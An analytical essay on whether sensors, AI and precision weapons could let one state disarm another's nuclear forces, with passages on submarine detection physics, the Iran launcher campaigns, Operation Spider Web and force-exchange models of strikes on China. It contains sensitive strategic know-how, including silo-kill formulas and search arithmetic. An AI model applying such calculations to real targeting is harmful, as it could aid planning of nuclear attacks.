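A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have carried instruments to detect this since the Second World War. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so:

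Detection range ∝ (*m* / *s*)^(1/3)

Here *m* is the strength of the submarine's magnetism and *s* is the weakest field the sensor can detect. A sensor that is 1,000 times more sensitive therefore has only ten times the range. The same rule limits the defender, since removing 99 per cent of a hull's magnetism cuts the detection range by a factor of less than five.

Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields through their effects on very small, sensitive physical systems. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a conventional magnetometer can detect a missile submarine with low magnetism from a few hundred metres away. A superconducting device (SQUID), invented in 1964, could in principle extend that range to a few kilometres, and a sensor at the theoretical limit might reach 10 kilometres.

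These are calculated ranges. Hospitals already use SQUIDs to map brain activity, but behind heavy shielding. At sea, natural changes in the Earth's field are many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest field a SQUID can measure. Fetter and Sankaran describe only laboratory demonstrations and report no trial in which a quantum sensor found a submarine at sea. Stefanick mentions a claimed range of 6 kilometres but also cites no trial to support it.

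Even a reliable sensor with a range of 5 kilometres would not make it practical to search the open ocean. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres within range of targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning that area once a day would take 10,000 drones constantly in the air or 100,000 under water. The defender could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine. The sensors would be more useful in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where they might detect a submarine too quiet for sonar.

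Other physical traces are detectable only at even shorter ranges. A quantum gravity sensor might detect a submarine's mass from a few hundred metres at best, and the hull's electric field falls below natural noise within tens of metres.

### Wakes and lasers from space

Some analysts have suggested that radar satellites could find submarines by the waves they raise on the surface. A submarine moving fast at shallow depth can raise waves 0.1 to 0.2 metres high. Fetter and Sankaran think a satellite might detect these, but only by examining a small area in detail, which requires already knowing where the submarine is. When a radar scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse.

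Depth and low speed remove the signal almost completely. In the standard theory of ship waves, depth *d* weakens the main waves behind a body moving at speed *U* by a factor of

e^(−*g* × *d* / *U*²)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 20 knots and a depth of 50 metres, about 1 per cent of the effect remains. At 5 knots and 100 metres, the factor is about 10^(−64), so there is nothing for any radar to detect, however good its software. A missile submarine on patrol has no need to go faster than that.

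A submarine also leaves turbulence behind it and disturbs the boundaries between warm and cold layers of water. These effects can spread upwards and change the roughness of the surface some distance behind the boat. Stefanick cites a 2017 simulation by Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin in which radar could identify such a wake in the right conditions. The chance of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was slow or deep, the wind was strong, or the radar was far away relative to its own speed. Stefanick finds no evidence that satellites could search the open ocean in this way. He thinks radar on aircraft might work against attack submarines in shallow seas, where the boats cannot go deep and may have to move quickly.

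Lasers can penetrate the upper layers of the sea, and Chinese scientists have proposed a satellite mission called Guanlan that would use them for ocean research. Stefanick estimates that a satellite searching for submarines would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts firing about 2,000 pulses a second. Clouds, which cover between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would still block the laser.

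### How many sensors would a search need?

A sensor that detects a submarine anywhere within 10 kilometres covers a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Watching a patrol area of 5 million square kilometres all at once would take about 16,000 such sensors if the circles could fit together without overlapping, but they must overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the number to about 19,000. The table ignores this overlap and assumes that the submarine moves at 5 knots.

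| What the hunter knows | Area to watch | Detection radius | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the patrol area | 5 million sq km | 10 km | 16,000 |
| Only the patrol area, but the boat is noisy | 5 million sq km | 50 km | 640 |
| Where the boat was 24 hours ago | 155,000 sq km | 10 km | 490 |
| Where the boat was 6 hours ago | 9,700 sq km | 10 km | 31 |
| That the boat must cross a 250 km strait | a line across the strait | 10 km | 13 |

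A cue helps greatly but is soon out of date. After less than six days at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere in an area as large as the original one. The figure for the strait is also optimistic for a slow submarine. The line needs 125 sensors if each has a range of only 1 kilometre, the low end of the estimate for towed arrays in the Miyako Strait.

Moving sensors can replace fixed ones, at the cost of time. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines searching for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms. The Americans also know which fifth of the sea each target is in, and nobody attacks them. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they move, they can wander into water that the hunters have already checked,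 and the chance of finding a given boat after time *t* becomes:

Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−*t* / *T*)

A search for five stationary submarines would take 63 days. If the submarines are moving, it would take about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding any given one, and the chance of having found all five would then be only 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five would be about 10 per cent. A disarming strike would also require the searchers to keep tracking each submarine they found until they had located the last.

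### What machine learning can add

Machine learning can help a sonar operator pick out faint patterns and distinguish submarines from ships, whales and other sources of noise. Stefanick concludes from published work that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics and older methods of signal processing. The networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to background noise, and he knows of no comprehensive study of how well they work when conditions change.

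If sound power in open water falls with the square of distance, software that can recognise a signal four times weaker would double each sensor's detection radius and cut the number of sensors needed from 16,000 to 4,000. To cut the number to 160, the software would have to recognise a signal 100 times weaker.

In the summer of 2026, the US Navy and Lockheed Martin tested a machine-learning sonar system during Rim of the Pacific, a multinational naval exercise. *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (Naval Today, 2026) describes the system as "rapidly retrainable", which would be valuable because the same submarine sounds different in different waters. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Navy used it to target submarines. An exercise is a much easier test than a hunt for missile submarines, since the crews know submarines are taking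 part. The system's value against a missile submarine depends on how far away it can detect a slow, quiet boat and how many false alarms it raises at that distance. Navies usually keep such figures secret.

Software can also combine reports from many sensors into tracks. This works well when reports are frequent and mostly correct, but with too many false reports, a tracking program can lose the real submarine even with unlimited computing power. Sending raw recordings to a central computer preserves faint signals that a single sensor would discard, but radio does not work at depth and underwater sound carries little data. Near a friendly coast, cables can carry the recordings instead. A defender there can also train its software on years of recorded local background noise, so Stefanick expects AI to help the side protecting its submarines at least as much as the side hunting them.

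The third use is steering uncrewed vehicles. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that large numbers of them could increasingly constrain missile submarines, and doubts that submarines can stay ahead indefinitely. Energy is the main obstacle. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval academy's calculation that a large underwater drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots. That is enough to follow a slow submarine for about 12 days, but the submarine's patrol may last more than two months. At twice the speed, the drone would run out of power after about 30 hours.

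Drones could take turns trailing a submarine, but each would need a replacement nearby wherever the submarine went. If drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 of them, and the submarine might hear the signals. Better autonomy does not change either limit. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, makes the same point about range, speed and communication in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026). The US Navy's large Orca drone was about five years late in July 2026.

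### Will the ocean become transparent?

The best-known forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide is *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University report by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues. It concludes that the oceans are likely, in most circumstances, to become transparent by the 2050s. A 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests this could happen by the 2030s. In its forecast, AI would direct the whole search, predicting where submarines will go much as meteorologists forecast the weather.

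China uses the phrase "transparent ocean" for its own programme. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a planned network in five layers, from the seabed to space. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during a joint anti-submarine exercise. In a statement to a US congressional commission, Erickson (2026) expects China's anti-submarine skills to improve over the next several years, although its submarine force still concentrates on attacking ships. Horowitz (2026), who testified to the same commission, calls China's undersea military expansion arguably the most consequential since the Cold War and says it is designed to undermine American superiority under water. In 2025 the Guardian called many of the announced advances speculative and suggested that only parts of the ocean may become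 easier to see into.

Recent technical work mostly supports the sceptics. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics still keeps the seas far from transparent. These conclusions are not fully independent, because Stefanick is a fellow at Brookings, and Fetter and Sankaran take their wake figures from his earlier book.

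The forecasts disagree partly because they cover different periods. Stefanick's covers "the next 20 years and beyond", while the Australian one concerns the 2050s, when submarines now under construction will still be in service. Nobody can rule out the invention of a new kind of sensor by then. But the forecasts for the 2030s would come true only if known methods improved by factors of hundreds or thousands in less than a decade. Faster progress in AI would not produce that improvement, because these methods are limited by too little signal rather than too little computing power.

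### China's noisier submarines

The sceptics' case is strongest for the American fleet. Stefanick considers the Ohio class probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and their replacements should be even quieter. Russia's newer Borei class may be nearly as quiet. US naval intelligence rated it only slightly noisier than the attack submarine *Severodvinsk*, which an American general described in 2021 as nearly on a par with American boats.

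China's six Type 094 submarines are easier to hear than American and Russian ones, but estimates of how much easier vary widely. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them "two magnitudes noisier." If that means 100 times the sound power, a sensor in open water could hear a Type 094 from ten times as far away, so 160 sensors could cover an area that would take 16,000 for the quieter submarines. This calculation doesn't hold in the shallow seas near China, where the seabed absorbs and scatters sound.

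The evidence Stefanick collects is more mixed. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Type 094 was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which were about as loud as the American Los Angeles class. A Chinese source from the early 2000s put the Type 094's noise level with that of the Los Angeles class, and the later Type 094A appears to be quieter. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese boats were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. He was arguing that the Navy should always follow them from port, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty.

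Noise also limits where the submarines can go. CSIS expects that in a crisis they would have to stay in protected waters near China, from which even the new JL-3 missile cannot reach most of the United States. To get closer, they would have to pass through the Miyako Strait, the Luzon Strait or another channel where an adversary would need few sensors to search for them. China keeps one Type 094 on patrol at a time, so an attack submarine that followed it from port would be trailing the only Chinese missile submarine at sea, at least until others sailed.

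## What have wartime hunts for missiles and bombers shown?

In 1991 American aircraft hunted Iraqi missile launchers for weeks without one confirmed success. In 2025 and 2026 Israel and the United States put a large share of Iran's launchers out of action, though probably a smaller one than they first announced. They succeeded mainly because they controlled the air, had spied on Iran for years and could keep armed drones over known bases. They could not count on controlling the air against Russia or China, and even in Iran they left many launchers working.

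### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired Scuds, which are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War. The pseudonymous writer Secretary of Defense Rock, in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, counts 88 launches. American aircraft patrolled the likely launch areas, and their crews saw 42 of the launches. They could locate the target well enough to drop weapons in only eight cases, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey of 1993, which PBS quotes. Their sensors usually could not pick out the launcher, even when the crews knew roughly where it was. Riley (1995), in a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports that post-war analysts could not identify any Scud that an attack had destroyed before launch.

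According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, American intelligence did not know how many launchers Iraq had or where the mobile ones were. Iraqi crews could set up and fire in under 30 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for Soviet crews using the original missile.

A study by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, found that Iraq used decoys, kept its radio traffic secure and operated its missile launchers among many other vehicles, so pilots attacked a large number of apparently false targets. The study contradicts the claim of a critic named Friedman that the launchers were unmasked. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, he complains that the Air Force could not find a handful of them on flat ground.

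### Was Iraq a misleading example?

For years specialists cited the Scud hunt as evidence that mobile missiles were safe. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green disputed this in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2014). They argued that the United States had gathered substantial intelligence on Soviet mobile missiles and submarines during the Cold War, had kept improving its methods afterwards, and had succeeded more often than most analysts realised. They considered Iraq a poor comparison because the United States had prepared far less for that search and had much less at stake in it than in a strike against Soviet nuclear forces.

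The US Navy's success in trailing Soviet missile submarines supports Long and Green's argument. But during the Cold War, the United States only found and followed Soviet launchers, mostly in peacetime. It never attacked them, and nobody knows how many it would have lost track of once they had scattered for war. This record can't support the conclusion that intelligence is no obstacle to a first strike, which is how a review for ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, interprets their article. Their narrower point, that preparation matters enormously, fits what happened in Iran.

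### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel prepared for years before it attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. It smuggled attack drones into the country, and its aircraft damaged Iran's best air defences in 2024. *The 12 Day War, Part II* (Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, 2025), a detailed account by a missile analyst, reports that Israel opened the attack by killing the missile force's commanders in a bunker where they had gathered, then bombed the tunnel entrances of underground bases near the Iraqi border. The missiles inside were mostly safe from bombs, but their crews could not get them out.

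Drones attacked launchers that did come out. *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that armed drones stayed over the relevant parts of Iran throughout the war and sometimes hit launchers shortly before they could fire. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* credits drones with more than 500 strikes and interdictions on launchers and other targets inside Iran.

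Israel's claims grew as the war went on. After a few days it said it had destroyed 120 launchers, which CSIS estimated was a third of the force. All Israel News reported that the military's summary after the ceasefire put the number at about 200, or "over 50%". The Times of Israel reported a military estimate of around 250, or two-thirds. All three figures imply that Iran started with roughly 360 to 400 launchers, so the claims differ mainly in how many Israel destroyed.

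Outsiders have not been able to confirm any of these totals. Janes, a defence intelligence company, found in satellite images that some missile bases were intact after the first wave of strikes. It also noticed that one Israeli video showed an old Scud launcher being destroyed, and that launcher's missiles cannot reach Israel. A tally that includes such launchers exaggerates how much safer Israel became.

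The fall in Iranian missile fire is better evidence that the campaign worked. Iran had reportedly planned a salvo of about 1,000 missiles. Its first salvo came 16 hours after the attack began, and it fired about 200 missiles that night and the next morning. It fired about 500 in the whole war, and no later salvo was as large as the first ones. The deaths of commanders and broken communications explain part of the drop, so it does not measure how many launchers Israel destroyed.

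### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and bombed Iran for nearly 40 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. *Race to the Bottom* (2026), from the analyst newsletter Missile Matters, attributes their success against launchers largely to pre-war intelligence on bases and dispersal routes, and to drones that flew over Iran almost unopposed. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post, drones watched about a dozen known underground bases. This is a far smaller task than searching a country's roads for launchers that have already dispersed.

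The table gives the main public estimates of Iran's launcher losses. They come from *Race to the Bottom*, The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026), a Soufan Center briefing (2026), the Lebanese site This Is Beirut, and the Washington Post report by Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump’s Hormuz Blockade for Months* (2026).

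| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Iran's launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Israeli Air Force | more than 300 destroyed | Missile Matters |
| 11 March | Israeli military | about 160 of 500 still working | The Algemeiner |
| Early April | US intelligence | about half intact | The Soufan Center |
| Early April | Israeli military officials | 20–25 per cent working | The Soufan Center |
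| End of the campaign | Israeli military | of 470, about 200 destroyed and 80 trapped underground | This Is Beirut |
| May | A US official | about 75 per cent retained | Strobel and colleagues |

Israel's early claims were probably too high. On 11 March its military believed about 340 launchers were out of action, but after four more weeks of bombing it put the number at 280. Iran may have repaired or dug out some of them in the meantime.

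The American estimate from May is harder to reconcile with the Israeli one. If Israel and the United States destroyed 200 of 470 launchers outright, Iran could have kept at most 57 per cent, even if it freed every trapped launcher. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Ynet's *US intelligence* notes that the American figure of one half may include launchers buried under rubble. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) points out that Israeli missile counts tend to leave out those that cannot reach Israel. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, puts the launcher losses at about half. It also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, called press accounts of a largely intact missile force "not accurate" but gave no figure.

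American officials preferred to cite the fall in launches. The United Arab Emirates reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three. The US defence secretary said that missile attacks on American forces were down 90 per cent by 19 March. But launches also fall when surviving crews save their missiles or wait for orders, and these statistics can't distinguish those crews from dead ones. Trapped launchers can also return. By early May Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

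Even months of peacetime surveillance did not settle how many missiles and launchers Iran had left. In November 2026 American intelligence estimated, with low confidence, that Iran held between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, as Ben Ari (2026) reported for the Israeli news site Ynet. Israel's highest claim for June 2025 would have left Iran with little more than 100 launchers, yet eight months later Israeli estimates were 470 to 500. Either Iran built or repaired more than 300 launchers in that time, or Israel had miscounted.

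### What AI did in the 2026 war

The main American system was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed from the Pentagon's Project Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines satellite and drone pictures, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map, then suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. Since late 2024 it has included Anthropic's language model Claude, which can help draw up and rank lists of targets such as missile batteries. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

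CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. That figure measures speed across the whole war, and only a small share of the targets were launchers. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets, of which just over 450, or about 3.5 per cent, were ballistic-missile targets.

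Public evidence on the use of AI against launchers is thin. Egozi, in *AI-Powered Target Bank Warfare*, cites defence sources who say the two countries used AI to strike "pop-up" targets, which appear only briefly. A launcher leaving a tunnel would be such a target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). AI probably shortened the time between seeing a launcher and hitting it. But drone operators already knew which bases to watch, so the war did little to test whether AI can find launchers that have disappeared into a large country.

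Fast targeting also depends on the accuracy of older records. On 28 February an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still marked the building as part of a base, although it had long been a school. Officials blamed human error, and Klare considers it unclear whether AI contributed. An outdated map of missile garrisons could misdirect a disarming strike in the same way, and the attacker would have no time to correct the error.

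### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Ukraine's Operation Spider Web is the only case here that targeted part of a nuclear power's strategic force. On 1 June 2025, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from compartments hidden in cargo trucks deep inside Russia. The service said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, including 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers at its main airfields, according to TWZ's *What We Know About Ukraine’s Mass Drone Assault On Russian Bombers*.

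Later counts of destroyed aircraft were much lower than Ukraine's, partly because Ukraine also counted damaged aircraft. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) cites American officials who said 11 strategic bombers were destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* gives about a dozen aircraft of all types. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage. Even so, Russia will struggle to replace the bombers it lost.

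AI had a limited role. The security service said that human operators worked alongside autonomous software, and that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their radio signal. It said their warheads went off automatically when the drones reached their assigned targets. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* could not verify this. The AI did not have to search for the bombers, because they were standing in the open at known airfields.

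The plan also partly failed. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) found that Ukraine had targeted five bases, but the munitions meant for Ukrainka exploded on the way. This was a disappointment in a conventional war, but the same failure in a disarming strike would leave a whole base of bombers able to take off.

### Would these methods work against a nuclear power?

Control of the air is the hardest condition to reproduce. It isn't sufficient, since coalition aircraft had it over Iraq in 1991 and still failed. But without it, drones could not have waited above Iran's missile bases. Iran's air defences were also unusually weak. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes poorly connected radars and missile batteries that Israel had been wearing down for over a year, and concludes that the same strategy seems infeasible against China. An attacker that spent days destroying Russian or Chinese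 air defences would also give the launchers time to scatter.

North Korea is the nuclear power most exposed to a campaign like Israel's. FPRI rates its air defences as bad as Iran's or worse, and its mountains make low-flying aircraft harder to detect. After seeing Iran's missiles trapped in their tunnels, North Korea's leaders could decide to disperse their own early in a crisis.

Secret agents do not need air superiority, and Spider Web showed that they can prepare an attack inside Russia without being caught. They are best suited to attacking targets that stay in one place, such as parked bombers, garrisons and tunnel entrances. To attack launchers on patrol, agents would need to learn each new position and have a weapon nearby. They would also have to do this for the whole force at once, and each additional team would make discovery more likely.

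Distance helped Iran even though its air defences had collapsed. As Israel hit the western bases, Iran fired more from places such as Isfahan and Shiraz, which slow drones took longer to reach. China is nearly six times the size of Iran, and Russia is about ten times the size. A missile can reach targets deep inside either country in half an hour, but unlike a drone it can't circle over a tunnel until a launcher comes out.

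Nuclear forces share some of Iran's weaknesses. Iran stored missile bodies and warheads separately in its tunnels, so crews needed time to assemble them before firing. China, India and Pakistan also keep most or all of their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A nuclear attacker would also have more destructive weapons than Israel did, so it could destroy launchers without locating them as precisely.

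But the attackers in Iran had weeks to watch which tunnels reopened, revise their target lists and strike again, while Iran's surviving launchers fired conventional missiles that Israel could endure. In June 2025 about 50 or 60 of these missiles hit Israel, even after one of the most successful surprise attacks in recent history. If a few had carried nuclear warheads, the result would have been a national catastrophe. At the end of the 2026 campaign, Israel claimed to have put 60 per cent of Iran's launchers out of action. An attacker that did the same to Russia's 198 mobile intercontinental launchers would leave about 79.

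American leaders faced a version of this problem in 1962, when the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The island was close to American air bases, and reconnaissance aircraft had photographed the launch sites. Even so, Riley records that the Air Force's best estimate was that an airstrike would destroy only 90 per cent of the missiles. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

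## Could one nuclear state disarm another now?

Public calculations suggest that a surprise American attack could destroy nearly all of China's silo-based missiles and most of its mobile ones, but they do not show that the United States would escape retaliation. No state could expect to disarm the United States or Russia, because both have too many weapons in too many places, including submarines at sea. North Korea is the most exposed of the nine nuclear states, but an attacker would not know how many weapons it had to find.

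### How a force-exchange model works

A force-exchange model estimates what a state would have left after its opponent struck first. The analyst lists the attacker's warheads, with their explosive power, accuracy and reliability, and the defender's missiles, with the hardness of their silos or shelters. The analyst also has to assume an alert level, which determines how many launchers have left their garrisons, and a chance that the attacker detects each of those. The calculation has four steps:

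1. Find the chance that one warhead destroys one target.
2. Assign warheads to targets, often two to each silo.
3. Multiply the number of launchers by the chance that each survives.
4. Convert the survivors into warheads that would land on the attacker, allowing for failed launches and missile defence.

For a silo, the first step uses a standard formula:

Chance of destruction = *R* × (1 − 0.5^((*r* / *c*)²))

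*R* is the chance that the missile and warhead work. The lethal radius *r* is the greatest distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo, and *c* is the median miss distance of working warheads. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of explosive power, so halving the median miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful.

Small errors in estimating missile accuracy cause large errors in predicting how many silos would survive an attack. Suppose an analyst gives a fully reliable warhead a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, but its real miss distance is twice the estimate, so the true chance is 44 per cent. Two such warheads on each of 200 silos would leave about 63 silos intact rather than the predicted two. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) shows that American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles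 during the Cold War, and so exaggerated how many American silos they could destroy.

### Has a new era of counterforce begun?

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known case that disarming strikes have become more feasible. They argue that accurate missiles have undermined hardening and better sensors are undermining concealment. Meanwhile, arms reductions have left fewer targets to hit.

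Lieber and Press's calculations for silos are the most precise part of the argument. The table applies their single-warhead estimates to 200 silos, with two warheads aimed at each. They published the figure of 42 survivors themselves, and the same arithmetic gives the other figures. The estimates come from *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, a short version of the argument from 2018, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief they wrote in 2017.

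| American warhead | Chance of destroying a silo | Silos left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile, 1985 | 9% | 166 |
| Best land-based missile, 1985 | 54% | 42 |
| Land-based missile, 2018 | 75% | 12–13 |
| Best submarine missile, 2018 version | 80% | 8 |
| Submarine missile, 2017 brief | 90% | 2 |

Lieber and Press write that a comparable strike in 2018 could destroy every silo. Based on the figures in the table, two warheads per silo would not be enough to do that, so the result depends on other improvements. The most important is rapid reprogramming, which lets a commander detect a failed missile and assign its target to another within minutes. The United States installed this capability in its land-based launch centres in the 1990s and on submarines in the early 2000s. Lieber and Press do not know whether its war plans make full use of it. Reprogramming works only for failures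 that show up early. If a warhead's fuze fails over the target, the attacker learns of it too late to hide the failure from the defender.

The new fuze that corrects for aiming error also lets many smaller submarine warheads destroy silos. According to *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* (Postol, 2017), only about 20 per cent of American submarine warheads could do this a decade earlier.

Lieber and Press also think that accuracy has nearly solved the problem of fratricide, in which one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads arriving nearby. Planners had to separate warheads by at least three to five seconds. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can destroy later arrivals, so a third warhead added little. If a warhead hits directly, the target is already destroyed and the dust doesn't matter. A missile that fails far away raises no dust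 over the target. The dust therefore protects a target only after a near miss, and near misses have become rare.

Their evidence on mobile missiles is thinner and rests mainly on their study of North Korea's roads. Drones would have to do most of the surveillance there, because existing American satellites could leave gaps of up to 90 minutes between images.

### What the critics answered

Carr and MacDonald, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted the calculation about silos but thought it mattered little, because only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos. That objection was reasonable in 2018, but China has since built more than 300 silos. Lieber and Press also replied that many states keep aircraft, mobile missiles and commanders in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons threaten too.

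The criticism of their argument about sensors has held up better. Carr and MacDonald objected that Lieber and Press listed improvements in searching without comparing them with improvements in hiding. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but said rich states would find them easier to afford. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote to the original article that the North Korean result does not carry over to countries as large as Russia and China.

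The biggest gap in Lieber and Press's argument is submarines. Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, objected that they had not established any serious threat to missile submarines at sea. They replied by citing the Cold War trailing of Soviet submarines and noting that new boats must evade sensors for another 30 or 40 years. The Soviet example is weak evidence, because today's American boats are much quieter. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object more specifically that Lieber and Press never estimated the greatest distance at which an opponent could hear American boats, an estimate needed to judge whether it could follow all of them.

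The two sides also disagree about policy. Lieber and Press want the United States to strengthen its counterforce capabilities and avoid further cuts to its arsenal. They think restraint would gain little because they expect the country to buy better sensors and precise weapons for conventional war anyway. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, von Hippel (2017) responds that advertising a first-strike capability encourages Russia to launch on warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. That danger counts against Lieber and Press's advice even if they are right about the technology.

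### Wu's model of China's forces

China is the most useful test because its arsenal is large enough to matter and has long been vulnerable. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, then at Renmin University in Beijing, modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every case, and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low.

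Mobile missiles were more vulnerable than they may appear. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, describes launchers that stayed in underground bases in peacetime, moved to hiding places after a warning, and drove to a launch site when ordered to fire. Each move gave satellites another chance to see them. A unit with the DF-21, a medium-range missile, needed six support vehicles, and crews could fire only from sites they had surveyed in advance. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance of spotting a launcher at each of three stages, it would have a seven-in-eight chance of spotting the launcher at least once. An early sighting would help only if the attacker could keep track of the launcher or strike before it moved.

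CSIS later applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a possible force in 2035. It found that an American nuclear attack in 2025 should leave no silos intact. In the 2035 case, no more than two or three silo-based missiles survived. The accompanying article assumes that China has filled its new silos with armed missiles, but the notes to the calculation assume that only half have warheads in peacetime. This discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion, because even twice as many survivors would be a tiny share of about 350 silos.

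Few mobile missiles survived in peacetime either. When the missiles were on high alert in the 2035 case, at most 22 launchers survived, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These figures assume that American reconnaissance keeps improving, that every mobile-missile brigade China now has or is forming receives its full number of launchers, and that some Chinese warheads fail.

The number of mobile launchers that survive a first strike depends most on alert level and detection. The table shows this for China's current 132 mobile intercontinental launchers. Its figures are simple calculations, not results from Wu or CSIS.

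| Chance of finding and tracking each launcher | Survivors if 90% of attacks on located launchers succeed | Survivors if 99% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (all in known garrisons) | 13 | 1 |
| 90% | 25 | 14 |
| 50% | 73 | 67 |

Once half the launchers are hidden, better weapons let the attacker destroy only six more. Moving launchers out of their garrisons makes a much larger difference, in China's favour, provided that crews can avoid detection afterwards. The most important assumption in a model is therefore how well launchers can avoid detection, which is also what governments keep most secret.

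CSIS warns against acting on its result because the United States would have to keep about half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, and a nuclear attack on China would use too many of the rest. Cruise missiles could replace some of those warheads, but they cannot reach silos deep inland, and the United States might already have fired many of them in a war with China. Glaser and Fetter (2016) had already argued that the United States should not try to maintain a damage-limitation capability against China.

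*Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) describes two war games about Taiwan, organised by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which a larger and more varied Chinese arsenal was better able to survive. These results seem to conflict with CSIS's but are compatible with them, because an arsenal can become harder to destroy than it used to be and still lose most of its missiles in a well-prepared attack. A war over Taiwan would also give China time to disperse its arsenal, whereas CSIS's worst results assume that it had not.

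### What the models leave out

Force-exchange models usually assume that weapons fail independently, but weapons of the same type share software, components and maintenance, so one fault could affect all of them. Unexpected winds or small variations in gravity can also push many warheads off target in the same direction. Engineers call this problem bias, and an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books (1981) discusses it. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, lists bias among the obstacles to a first strike, along with unreliable missiles and the difficulty of timing so many arrivals.

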